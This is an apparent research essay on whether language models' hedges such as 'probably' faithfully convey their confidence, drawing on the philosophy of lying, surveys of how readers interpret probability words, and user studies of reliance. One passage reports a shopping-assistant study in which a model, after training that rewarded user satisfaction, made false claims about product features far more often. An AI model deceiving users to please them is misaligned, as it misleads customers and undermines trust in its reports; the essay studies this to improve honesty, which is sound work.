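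"Possibly 1931" at 0.95 confidence is an underclaim. The speaker believes the date she gives, and "possibly" commits her to very little, so it isn't a lie on Marsili's account. Another philosopher, Gabriel Falkenberg, calls understatements "soft lies". Marsili finds the label misleading, because many understatements aren't lies, and one that is forceful and insincere enough could be as serious as any other lie. Jung's subtraction gives a negative number for this underclaim. If only the size of the difference mattered, the underclaim would be the worst lie of the four, which is hard to accept.

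The listener who hears "possibly" also ends up closer to the truth, since the bridge didn't open in 1931. The speaker deserves no credit for that, because she expected to make him less accurate and, like Ibbieta, was wrong about the facts.

### Does a model have to intend anything?

The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive. Marsili reports growing agreement among philosophers that this intention isn't necessary, and that lying depends on whether the speaker genuinely asserts the claim and so takes responsibility for its truth. Researchers who study models also disagree about intention. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, includes it in its definition of lying. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out of its definition of deception because nobody has established how useful it is to attribute intentions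 to models. It borrows an approach from the study of animal behaviour, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. Attributing beliefs to language models is difficult because what they seem to believe changes easily with context, and because they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a model that answers 1931 in 12 of 20 ordinary conversations might do so in all 20 if the prompt began by describing a confident tour guide.

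An evaluator can identify overclaiming without settling any of this, by comparing the wording with how often the model's replies agree.

Intention matters more when a model is accused of lying. A model that says "Probably 1931" when only four of its 20 replies give that year might be lying, or it might be misusing "probably", as someone learning English could. Marsili requires that a liar meet the insincerity condition knowingly, which excludes people who are mistaken about their own beliefs or about what they have said. An evaluator could look for something comparable in a model. If the model used "probably" accurately on most questions and misused it only when a false impression helped it complete a task, it would be unlikely that it simply misunderstood the word.

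But honesty requires more than not lying. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any internal state. This definition doesn't mention intention, so a model can fail it without lying, for example by saying "possibly 1931" when its confidence is 0.95, or "1931" with no hedge when its confidence is 0.6.

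### Hedges that match by imitation or habit

Lin and colleagues' definition also rules out calibration that comes from imitating a calibrated person. A model might learn that historians often write "probably" before the dates of minor bridges, and copy the habit. If the historians were right 60% of the time and the model happened to be right about as often, its use of "probably" would be factually calibrated but would reflect the historians' uncertainty rather than its own.

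One way to detect imitation is to ask questions whose difficulty differs between the model and the people it learned from. GPT-3 did better than most humans on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. Lin and colleagues trained it to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic problems, where copying human confidence would have made it poorly calibrated. It remained moderately calibrated when they changed the type of problem, and simple cues such as the size of the numbers didn't explain its performance. They concluded that it was unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

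That conclusion is reasonable, but confidence can match accuracy without reporting an internal state. Lin and colleagues offer tentative evidence that GPT-3's stated confidence does report one. Before they trained the model to state its confidence, its internal representations of questions and answers already separated correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, so it had information about correctness that its stated confidence could draw on.

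A model might also hedge out of stylistic habit, writing "probably" or "it may be" because such phrases sound careful, regardless of how confident it is. This is closer to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense than to lying, because the model words its claim without regard to what it represents as true, rather than to steer the user away from it.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantify this idea. They present a model with statements, estimate the probability it internally assigns to each one, and record whether it tells the user the statement is true or false. The Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and what the model tells the user.

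A model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. Any errors are then honest mistakes, because the model is saying what it "believes". If it denies the first two and affirms the others, the correlation is about −0.99. The index is still about 0.01, because a liar's claims depend on her beliefs as closely as an honest person's do, but the negative correlation shows that the model is lying. If it affirms the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. Its claims then have no linear relationship to its internal probabilities, which is how Liang and colleagues measure indifference to truth.

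One study tested language models acting as shopping assistants. When Llama-3-8b, a small open model, had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of scenarios. After training that rewarded it for satisfying users, it did so in 84.5%. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after the training. The model's internal estimates did not worsen to the same degree, so it seems to have become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

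A model can hedge and still be bullshitting. Liang and colleagues count "weasel words", vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid a firm statement, as one form of bullshit. Their example is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."

The index is based on correlation, so it doesn't measure whether hedges match the overall level of confidence. A model that used "certainly" at 0.6 confidence and "probably" at 0.2 would overclaim every time, but it would still score well on a version of the index adapted to hedges because its wording would consistently track its confidence.

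Some evidence suggests that models' spontaneous hedges are partly habit. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording scored 0.56 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. Some questions left out information needed to identify what they were about, so the models had to guess. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the study compared hedges with correctness, not with internal confidence, and models that were confident in their guesses would produce much the same pattern.

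A model that says "probably" before every answer gives a faithful reply about the bridge only by accident, because it would have used the same word at a confidence of 0.2 or 0.95. On Marsili's account the reply is still not insincere, since the word matches the model's confidence.

It seems best to say that the reply is accurate but the model isn't being honest in giving it. Ibbieta's statement was accurate too. The difference matters to the user even though she got a correct report, because she can't tell when the habit fits. The word therefore gives her no reason to rely on the date any more or less than on the model's other answers.

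The hedge is honest only if the model would have chosen a different one had its confidence been different, such as "almost certainly" if 19 of the 20 replies had agreed. It needn't matter that the model first learned the word by imitation. People also learn to say "probably" by copying others, and it becomes an honest report when they start using it according to how sure they are.

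## What probability do readers hear in "probably" and "I think"?

A model that matches its hedges to its confidence can still mislead readers who attach different probabilities to those words. In surveys since the 1960s, English speakers have typically put "probably" at 0.7 or 0.75, but individual answers vary widely. The bridge example assumed instead that everyone hears it as 0.6.

### How likely is a "serious possibility"?

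In March 1951, American intelligence officials concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the drafting, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

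Kent responded by drawing up a scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. He treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable" and hoped people would use "we think" the same way. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a false precision. He conceded that many readers would miss the exact meaning no matter how carefully a writer chose the word.

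Defining the words in advance doesn't seem to help much. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) describes a study in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia." The officers knew Kent's scale but didn't follow it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has the same problem. Its reports define "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. David Budescu and other psychologists have asked people what probabilities they take from sentences in the reports. A scale based on American readers' answers would put "likely" at roughly 45% to 65%, below the official range, and "very likely" at 65% or above.

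*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 people interpreted probabilities more in line with an official scale when they saw a number, with or without a probability word, than when they saw the word alone. A chatbot's developer probably couldn't settle what "probably" means by publishing a glossary, but the chatbot could write "probably (about 60%)".

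### Typical readings

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who gave each phrase a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this standard, but "believe", "might" and "possibly" did not.

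In a newer survey, reported on the University of Illinois page, Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider questioned 123 of his social media contacts, mostly undergraduates. Machine-learning researchers have since used their answers as a record of how people read hedges. More than 5,000 people rated 19 phrases in an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of answers for each phrase.

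| Phrase | Wark's analysts: most common answer (share within 10 points) | University of Illinois: median (middle half of answers) | Thimons: median (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 90% (99%) | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (90–99%) |
| "Probably" or "probable" | 75% (90%) | 70% (60–75%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| "I think" (nearest phrase: "believe" or "we believe") | 70% (55%) | 75% (65–85%) | Not asked |
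| "Maybe" (nearest phrase: "might" or "might happen") | 50% (66%) | Not asked | 40% (15–60%) |
| "Unlikely" | 20% (80%) | 20% (10–30%) | 20% (5–30%) |

The typical values have changed little in half a century. People agree most about "almost certain" and much less about "believe" and "might".

None of these surveys asked about "I think". The closest term they covered is "believe", but barely half of Wark's analysts gave it a probability within 10 points of the most common answer. "We believe" in an official report may also sound firmer than one speaker's "I think". So 0.7 is only a rough guess for "I think", and a measure of faithful calibration that gives the phrase an exact value relies on weak evidence.

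*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. On average, people took "perhaps" to mean a 50% chance, and even "impossible" averaged 7% and "definite" only 95%. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the results differed between studies by more than chance would explain, so a pooled average may not fit a given audience. The order of the phrases from least to most likely seems more dependable. Vogel and colleagues cite research in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases similarly but gave them considerably different numbers.

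By these figures, a model that answers the bridge question with "Probably 1931" when its confidence is 0.6 overstates that confidence by 0.1 to 0.15 for a typical reader. "There's a better than even chance it was 1931" would be closer, since the median reading of "better than even" in Kucharski's quiz was 60%, and most answers fell between 51% and 65%.

### Why readings differ

Much of the variation is between individuals. Vogel and colleagues cite work by Budescu and the psychologist Thomas Wallsten which found that people are fairly consistent in how they use and interpret probability phrases. Wallsten and Mandeep Dhami later argued that each person has a stable vocabulary of uncertainty, which may differ considerably from other people's. One reader might always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

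A reader's nationality or age doesn't help much in predicting what probability she hears in these words. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski estimates that American quiz participants gave numbers only 1.03 times as high as British participants did, other things being equal. Age made a similarly small difference. But most participants were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so the quiz can't show how the general population reads these words.

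The same person can also read a word differently in different contexts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggests that this is partly because readers consider the base rate, or how common an event is. A patient may hear a higher probability when a doctor says they "possibly" have a cold than when the doctor says they "possibly" have a rare disease, because the patient knows that colds are common.

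High stakes can raise the probability that readers hear in a hedge. A doctor might say "possibly" to soften bad news, and a patient who suspects this will take a serious diagnosis to be more probable than the word suggests. People don't have that reason to hedge about the date a bridge opened, so readings from medical studies may not apply to factual questions.

Context doesn't always change how readers interpret a phrase by much. Wark put some phrases into sentences from intelligence documents, and the most common reading of each stayed within 10 percentage points of its reading in isolation. "Believe", for example, rose from 70% to 80%. But he used only one sentence for most phrases, and some respondents may have known about the events described.

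Phrases also direct a reader's attention. "There's a chance it was 1931" and "It's doubtful that it was 1931" could both express a confidence of 0.3, but the first can lead the reader to consider why 1931 might be right, and the second to look for another year. Teigen, a psychologist who has written about such phrases since the 1980s, argues that they convey more than a number, whether or not the speaker intends it. If 1931 were the model's best guess and every other year were far less probable, "doubtful" would steer the reader away from the most useful date, and a measure that recorded only the number would not detect the problem.

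### Why a curve represents a hedge better than a number

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each hedge as a probability distribution, a curve showing how much weight falls on each value between 0 and 1. They use a distribution because a single number would hide two kinds of variation. A person who says "high confidence" usually means a range, such as 80% to 100%, and different people mean different ranges.

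In Kucharski's data, the median reading of "realistic possibility" was 60%, the same as for "better than even". Judged by the median alone, either phrase would match a confidence of 0.6. But the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80% for "realistic possibility", compared with 51% to 65% for "better than even". A model that used "realistic possibility" to express 0.6 confidence would therefore leave many readers far too doubtful or far too confident.

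Wang and colleagues represent phrases such as "maybe" with Beta distributions, which are curves on the scale from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and increasing both numbers in proportion makes the curve narrower. They suggest α = β = 2 for "maybe", which gives a broad hump centred on 0.5, with about 69% of its area between 0.25 and 0.75. A curve for "almost certain" would be narrow and close to 1.

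A Beta curve can't show whether readers agree on a vague meaning or each have a precise but different meaning in mind. It also can't have two separate humps in the middle of the scale, so it would poorly represent a phrase like "serious possibility", for which the analysts' answers in Wark's survey had two peaks.

### Hedges in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected such readings in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write the correct answers to the same 100 multiple-choice questions in each language, at four levels of confidence from "lowest" to "high". They then selected 80 answers per language, 20 from each level.

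Ten native speakers of each language read the answers and marked the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each one, judging only by the wording. Terranova and colleagues excluded anyone who gave a very confident answer a minimum below 40% or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. This left ten readers each for English, French, German and Italian, nine for Japanese, eight for Chinese and seven for Hindi. The rule removes careless readers, but it may also remove careful ones who understand the phrases unusually, which would make disagreement look smaller than it is.

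Even a single reader heard a range. The average interval was 0.23 wide in English, 0.22 in Italian and 0.29 in Hindi.

Terranova and colleagues fitted a Beta curve to the readers' intervals for each answer. They calculated how much of the curve's area fell inside each reader's interval, then chose α and β to maximize the product of these shares. This method captures disagreement between readers better than the vagueness that each of them heard. If one reader gives 0.5 to 0.8 and another gives 0.6 to 0.9, a very narrow curve at 0.7 gets a nearly perfect score because it lies almost entirely inside both intervals, even though each reader gave a range 0.3 wide.

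The languages differed at every level of confidence, most of all at the two extremes:

- At the lowest level, Italian and Hindi readers heard more confidence than readers of the other five languages.
- At the next level, English and German readers gave higher values than Italian and Hindi readers, who in turn gave higher values than Japanese and Chinese readers.
- At the moderate level, the only clear differences were that English and Italian readers gave higher values than Japanese readers.
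- At the high level, Japanese readers heard less confidence than readers of any other language.

GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so the results don't show that Italians hear more confidence in the same words. Its least confident Italian phrases may simply have been stronger than its least confident English ones. With ten or fewer readers per language, a few unusual people could also have affected the results. Whatever the cause, a model that expresses "high confidence" in Japanese may sound less sure to users than it does in English, so a developer can't check its hedges in one language and assume that they work in the rest.

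For about 11% of the answers, the readers' intervals didn't form one continuous block. The rate was 25% for Japanese answers but only about 1% for Chinese ones. In 8 of the 11 English cases, one reader disagreed with all the others. Real splits appeared in English for "I guess d", "There's a chance this is correct" and "I barely have any confidence in this". Some of the Japanese splits involved double hedges, such as one meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a." Readers seemed to disagree about whether two hedges together meant almost no confidence or just moderate doubt.

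### How models read the same words

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that two early language models, GPT-2 and a version of RoBERTa, were "very little influenced" by words such as "probably", although both learned quickly with further training.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belém, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 10 models converted hedging phrases into numbers much as people do. The models were asked how sure someone else was, but their answers depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was actually true.

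That bias matters if an evaluator uses a model to judge how decisive replies sound. If the model has information that the bridge opened in 1934, it might rate "Probably 1931" as less confident than a user who didn't know the date would. The score would then partly measure accuracy, which faithful calibration is supposed to leave out.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models with the 123 people in the Illinois survey. GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from theirs on 11 of 17 phrases, and the more capable GPT-4's differed on 12. Both models matched people's median for "about even", and GPT-4 also matched it for "almost certain". But GPT-4's median was off by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely" and by 15 for "likely". Many differences between human readers are at least this large, but the models' gaps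 could still do harm because they shift readers in one direction, while disagreements between individuals partly cancel out.

When the sentences were about "he" or "she", the models' answers also varied less than people's, and for some phrases they were all the same number. A model that always gives "highly likely" the same probability is a poor guide to how a varied audience will interpret it. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points between questions in English and Chinese, though the gap was much smaller for most phrases.

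A chatbot has to choose hedges as well as interpret them. Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4 lists of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent, sometimes choosing the same phrase when the probabilities called for different ones. Asking it to reason step by step helped little.

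GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones may read hedges differently. In *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026), one of the researchers describes a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. Such a model would understate its confidence to that reader every time it used the word, even though it used the word consistently.

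### Whose reading counts?

Kent and the State Department official understood "serious possibility" differently, but neither was dishonest. Kent had chosen words he thought would convey his meaning. Misunderstandings like this make it hard to say how much confidence a speaker has conveyed.

If a hedge expressed whatever probability the speaker intended, almost any usage would be excusable, even that of a model that always attached "perhaps" to answers it was nearly sure of.

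Letting each listener decide what "probably" means goes too far, because the same reply would then be accurate for one user and an overclaim for another. That standard may be right for two friends who know each other's habits, but a chatbot usually doesn't know how a particular user understands the word.

The best standard for what a hedge means seems to be how readers of the language ordinarily understand it in that kind of conversation, including how much they disagree. A speaker is merely imprecise if her confidence falls within the usual range of interpretations, but she misrepresents it if it falls well outside that range, even if a few listeners happen to understand her correctly. For example, "Probably 1931" is a clear overclaim at a confidence of 0.3.

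A confidence of 0.6 is at the very edge of the range that readers associate with "probably". Only about a tenth of the people in Kucharski's quiz put "probable" below 60%, and the median was 75%. A person who says "probably" once at that level of confidence can reasonably say that the word is vague. That excuse is weaker for a model that does so in millions of conversations, because it will leave far more users too confident than too doubtful. The model's developers can predict this from the surveys, and they could avoid most of these misreadings by having the model say "slightly better than even" or add the number.

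## Do hedges help people judge when to rely on an answer?

A hedge is useful if it leads people to rely on right answers and check or reject wrong ones. It can also make them warier of everything the model writes, which is usually less valuable.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a user accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. She accepts 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones. If hedges make her equally warier of all the answers, so that she accepts only half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, she accepts 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. She now believes fewer falsehoods, but still only 60% of what she accepts is true. If hedges instead lead her to accept 30% of the wrong answers and still 80% of the right ones, she accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and 80% of what she accepts is true.

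Hedges help people judge when to rely on an answer if they reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. An experiment that reports only a fall in trust doesn't show whether this happened.

### How people judge a model's usual answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that individual answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. Each person saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Participants couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

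In one experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. They tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy and were poor at spotting wrong answers. When a random right answer was compared with a random wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's ratings were higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

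The other 179 people read replies that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Their estimates rose with each level. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that wording had an even stronger effect. People relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the trend is clear.

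Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the replies, from a bare hedged answer of about nine words to a full explanation, which for GPT-3.5 typically ran to 115 words. People trusted the longer replies more but were no better at telling which were right. A long, fluent justification after "I'm not sure" may therefore weaken the effect of the hedge.

### Hedges placed at random

People clearly notice hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) placed hedges at random to test what a hedge does when it carries no information about whether the answer is right. In their study, *I'm Not Sure, But*, 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked.

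Three groups saw answers to eight questions from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. The answers shown to the first group had no hedges. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers.

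| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

The rise in accuracy is surprising, because people can't tell from a random hedge which answers are wrong. The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They accepted 48% of the wrong answers with a hedge and 56% of those without, while their acceptance of right answers barely fell, from 92% to 89%. Impersonal hedges produced something closer to general distrust, cutting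 acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% and of right ones from 95% to 83%.

First-person hedges also seem to have affected how people judged answers without a hedge. People who saw them accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. In their comments, they were more likely than people in the impersonal group to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%), which may have led them to doubt its other answers too. Kim and colleagues treat the comparison of right and wrong answers as exploratory, so these patterns need confirming.

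A much larger experiment found weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Most also saw an indicator of confidence, of sources or of both. Confidence appeared as a "high" or "low" label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the reply itself, such as a suggestion to double-check. As in the medical study, the confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

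People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and people who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. The indicator moved ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it changed how much people trusted an answer but didn't help them judge whether it was right. People did not judge accuracy well on their own either. They rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

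Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Before this, the type of indicator had made a small difference to their trust in the chatbot. Afterwards that difference disappeared, and correctness had a very large effect. People normally need a hedge before they know whether an answer is right, and it adds little once they do, so this result doesn't show that hedges are useless.

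The design may also explain the small effects. Each participant saw only one exchange, so someone shown a "low confidence" label had no other reply to compare it with. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw 40 exchanges and could compare doubtful replies with confident ones.

### Hedges that follow the truth or the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used their existing data to simulate a faithful model, one whose hedges match its confidence. They discarded every rating in which the two didn't match, leaving "I am not sure" only on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" only on high-confidence ones. In the remaining ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely, and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, than people who had read the usual explanations.

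This improvement is expected because the models' confidence predicted accuracy fairly well. It may be smaller in everyday use, since the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence. If a model is highly confident about nearly everything a user asks, faithful hedges will rarely vary.

Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped people judge its answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A hedge can show people that an answer is doubtful, but they need another source to find the right one. The participants in the medical study could use the internet, which may be why their doubts helped them somewhat.

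Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared two ways of placing the same hedge. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and an AI (GPT-4.1) sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes a piece and the AI places one. In the standard version, the person can't see which piece the AI chose, and the AI's reply may just repeat the description.

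The researchers recruited 210 people in the United Kingdom, divided them into five groups of about 42, and asked them to judge the AI's moves from the person's point of view. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the AI had placed the intended piece, then chose whether to accept the move or intervene. The AI placed the intended piece about 36% of the time.

For the "hedged" group, the researchers added an expression of uncertainty to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. They could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong. No deployed model could copy the method, so the result indicates what hedges could achieve if they appeared only on wrong answers.

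For the "self-hedged" group, the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model to divide probability among all 24 pieces. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. Entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one piece and about 3.18 if it treats all 24 as equally likely. The researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy exceeded 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. They chose this threshold so that the model would hedge about as often as it was wrong.

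Both groups also read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Another group saw the description without hedges, and the remaining two groups saw the AI's original message, either alone or with a view of its board.

| Group | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Average rating of correct moves minus wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message only | 79.0% | 78.3% | −0.1 |
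| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 27.7 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 8.8 |
| Original message and view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 26.6 |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the message included a description and well-placed hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

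However, the description alone accounts for about 17 points of the rise from −0.1 to 27.7. The hedges added roughly 11 more, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. Their effect on what people chose to do is clearer. Compared with the description alone, well-aimed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and acceptance of correct moves by only 5.

The self-hedges did the reverse, cutting acceptance of correct moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. Neither change was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the self-hedges helped people judge which moves to trust. People did notice these hedges, since they rated the AI as sounding about equally unsure in both hedged groups. But the hedges weren't on wrong moves often enough to help. Of the 42 moves with a self-hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, and because about 64% of all the moves were wrong, placing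 the hedges at random would have done nearly as well.

Misplaced hedges can do harm in two ways. People accepted 87% of the 13 correct moves when the moves had no hedge, but only 49% when they had one. People also accepted wrong moves without a self-hedge slightly more often than the group that saw no hedges at all (62% against 56%). This difference may be due to chance, or it may arise because readers who have seen a system hedge take a reply without a hedge as a sign that the system is sure.

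The self-hedge is closer to a faithful hedge than the other one, but it seems to have failed here because the model's uncertainty was uninformative. Across all the recorded moves, when one correct move and one wrong move are picked at random, GPT-4.1 gave a higher probability to the piece it placed in the correct move about 65% of the time. On the moves used in this study, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. For the models studied by Steyvers and colleagues, the figure was 75% or more, and matching the hedges to the model's confidence did help people.

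Faithful hedging therefore has little to offer users on tasks where a model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

### Hedges that readers discount

Reliance also depends on the language the hedge is written in. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited English speakers who were also fluent in French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question appeared above the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. People chose either to use the AI's response or to look up the answer later.

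People relied on replies that opened with a strong expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain", 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. Because the same people answered in both languages, the difference can't be due to Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

Rathi and colleagues note that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so listeners have less reason to read them as real doubt. Models reproduce this pattern. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak. A developer who counted hedges might conclude that the model was suitably cautious in Japanese, even though Japanese readers had learned to disregard many of those hedges.

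This experiment measures how much people rely on a phrase, but it can't show whether they rely on the right answers, because the participants saw no answers. It may also exaggerate the influence of wording, since the participants had nothing else to judge by. The comparison between languages is more reliable because the same limitation applied to both.

### Do users punish hedging?

A developer might object that users prefer confident answers, so they will either ignore a chatbot's hedges or switch to a rival that sounds more confident.

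Most of these experiments found that hedges changed what people believed or did, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that people ignore them, though people do discount hedges in some settings, as in Japanese. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a confidence indicator could show "how much research I should put in myself".

There is better evidence that hedging can make people less willing to use a system. In the study by Kim and colleagues, willingness to use the system averaged 3.25 out of 5 among people who saw no hedges and 2.91 among those who saw first-person hedges. One participant complained that its answers were "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't lower willingness, but they did less to improve accuracy, so a developer may not be able to keep the gain in accuracy and avoid the drop in willingness just by rewording the hedge.

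People who became less keen to use the system were arguably right. It was wrong half the time, and people who had no access to it answered more questions correctly than people who saw its unhedged answers. It also hedged at random, so users couldn't learn to use its hedges to tell which answers were wrong. A model that hedged mostly on its wrong answers might fare better, but this experiment can't show that.

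In the puzzle study, what people liked also conflicted with what helped them. People who saw only the AI's original message rated the interaction smoothest, at 4.08 out of 5, even though they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. The group with well-aimed hedges rated it 3.29, but people who saw the description without hedges rated it only 3.38, and those who saw the view of the board gave the lowest rating, 3.00. These three groups probably gave lower ratings because they discovered that the AI kept making mistakes, whether through hedges or in another way.

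People also react more harshly to confident errors. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after the correct answer was revealed if the chatbot had shown high confidence, and by 0.41 if it had shown low confidence. Part of the difference may arise because confident answers started with more trust to lose, but the interviews also suggest that confident errors bother people more. One person said of a wrong answer marked as high confidence, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Another was more forgiving of a wrong answer marked as low confidence because it had at least come with a warning.

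People say they want such warnings. In a survey of 1,000 American users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 59% said so about everyday information. But survey answers may not predict which chatbot people return to. Each of these experiments also tested people in a single session, so they couldn't learn over weeks of use whether to trust a system's hedges.

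The objection is strongest against developers who judge a chatbot by how satisfied people are right after a reply, before they have found any errors. In the puzzle study, the message that did best on that measure left people unable to tell right moves from wrong ones. A preference for confident answers can also affect how models are trained, if the people who rate the answers share it.

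## How is a model's underlying confidence measured?

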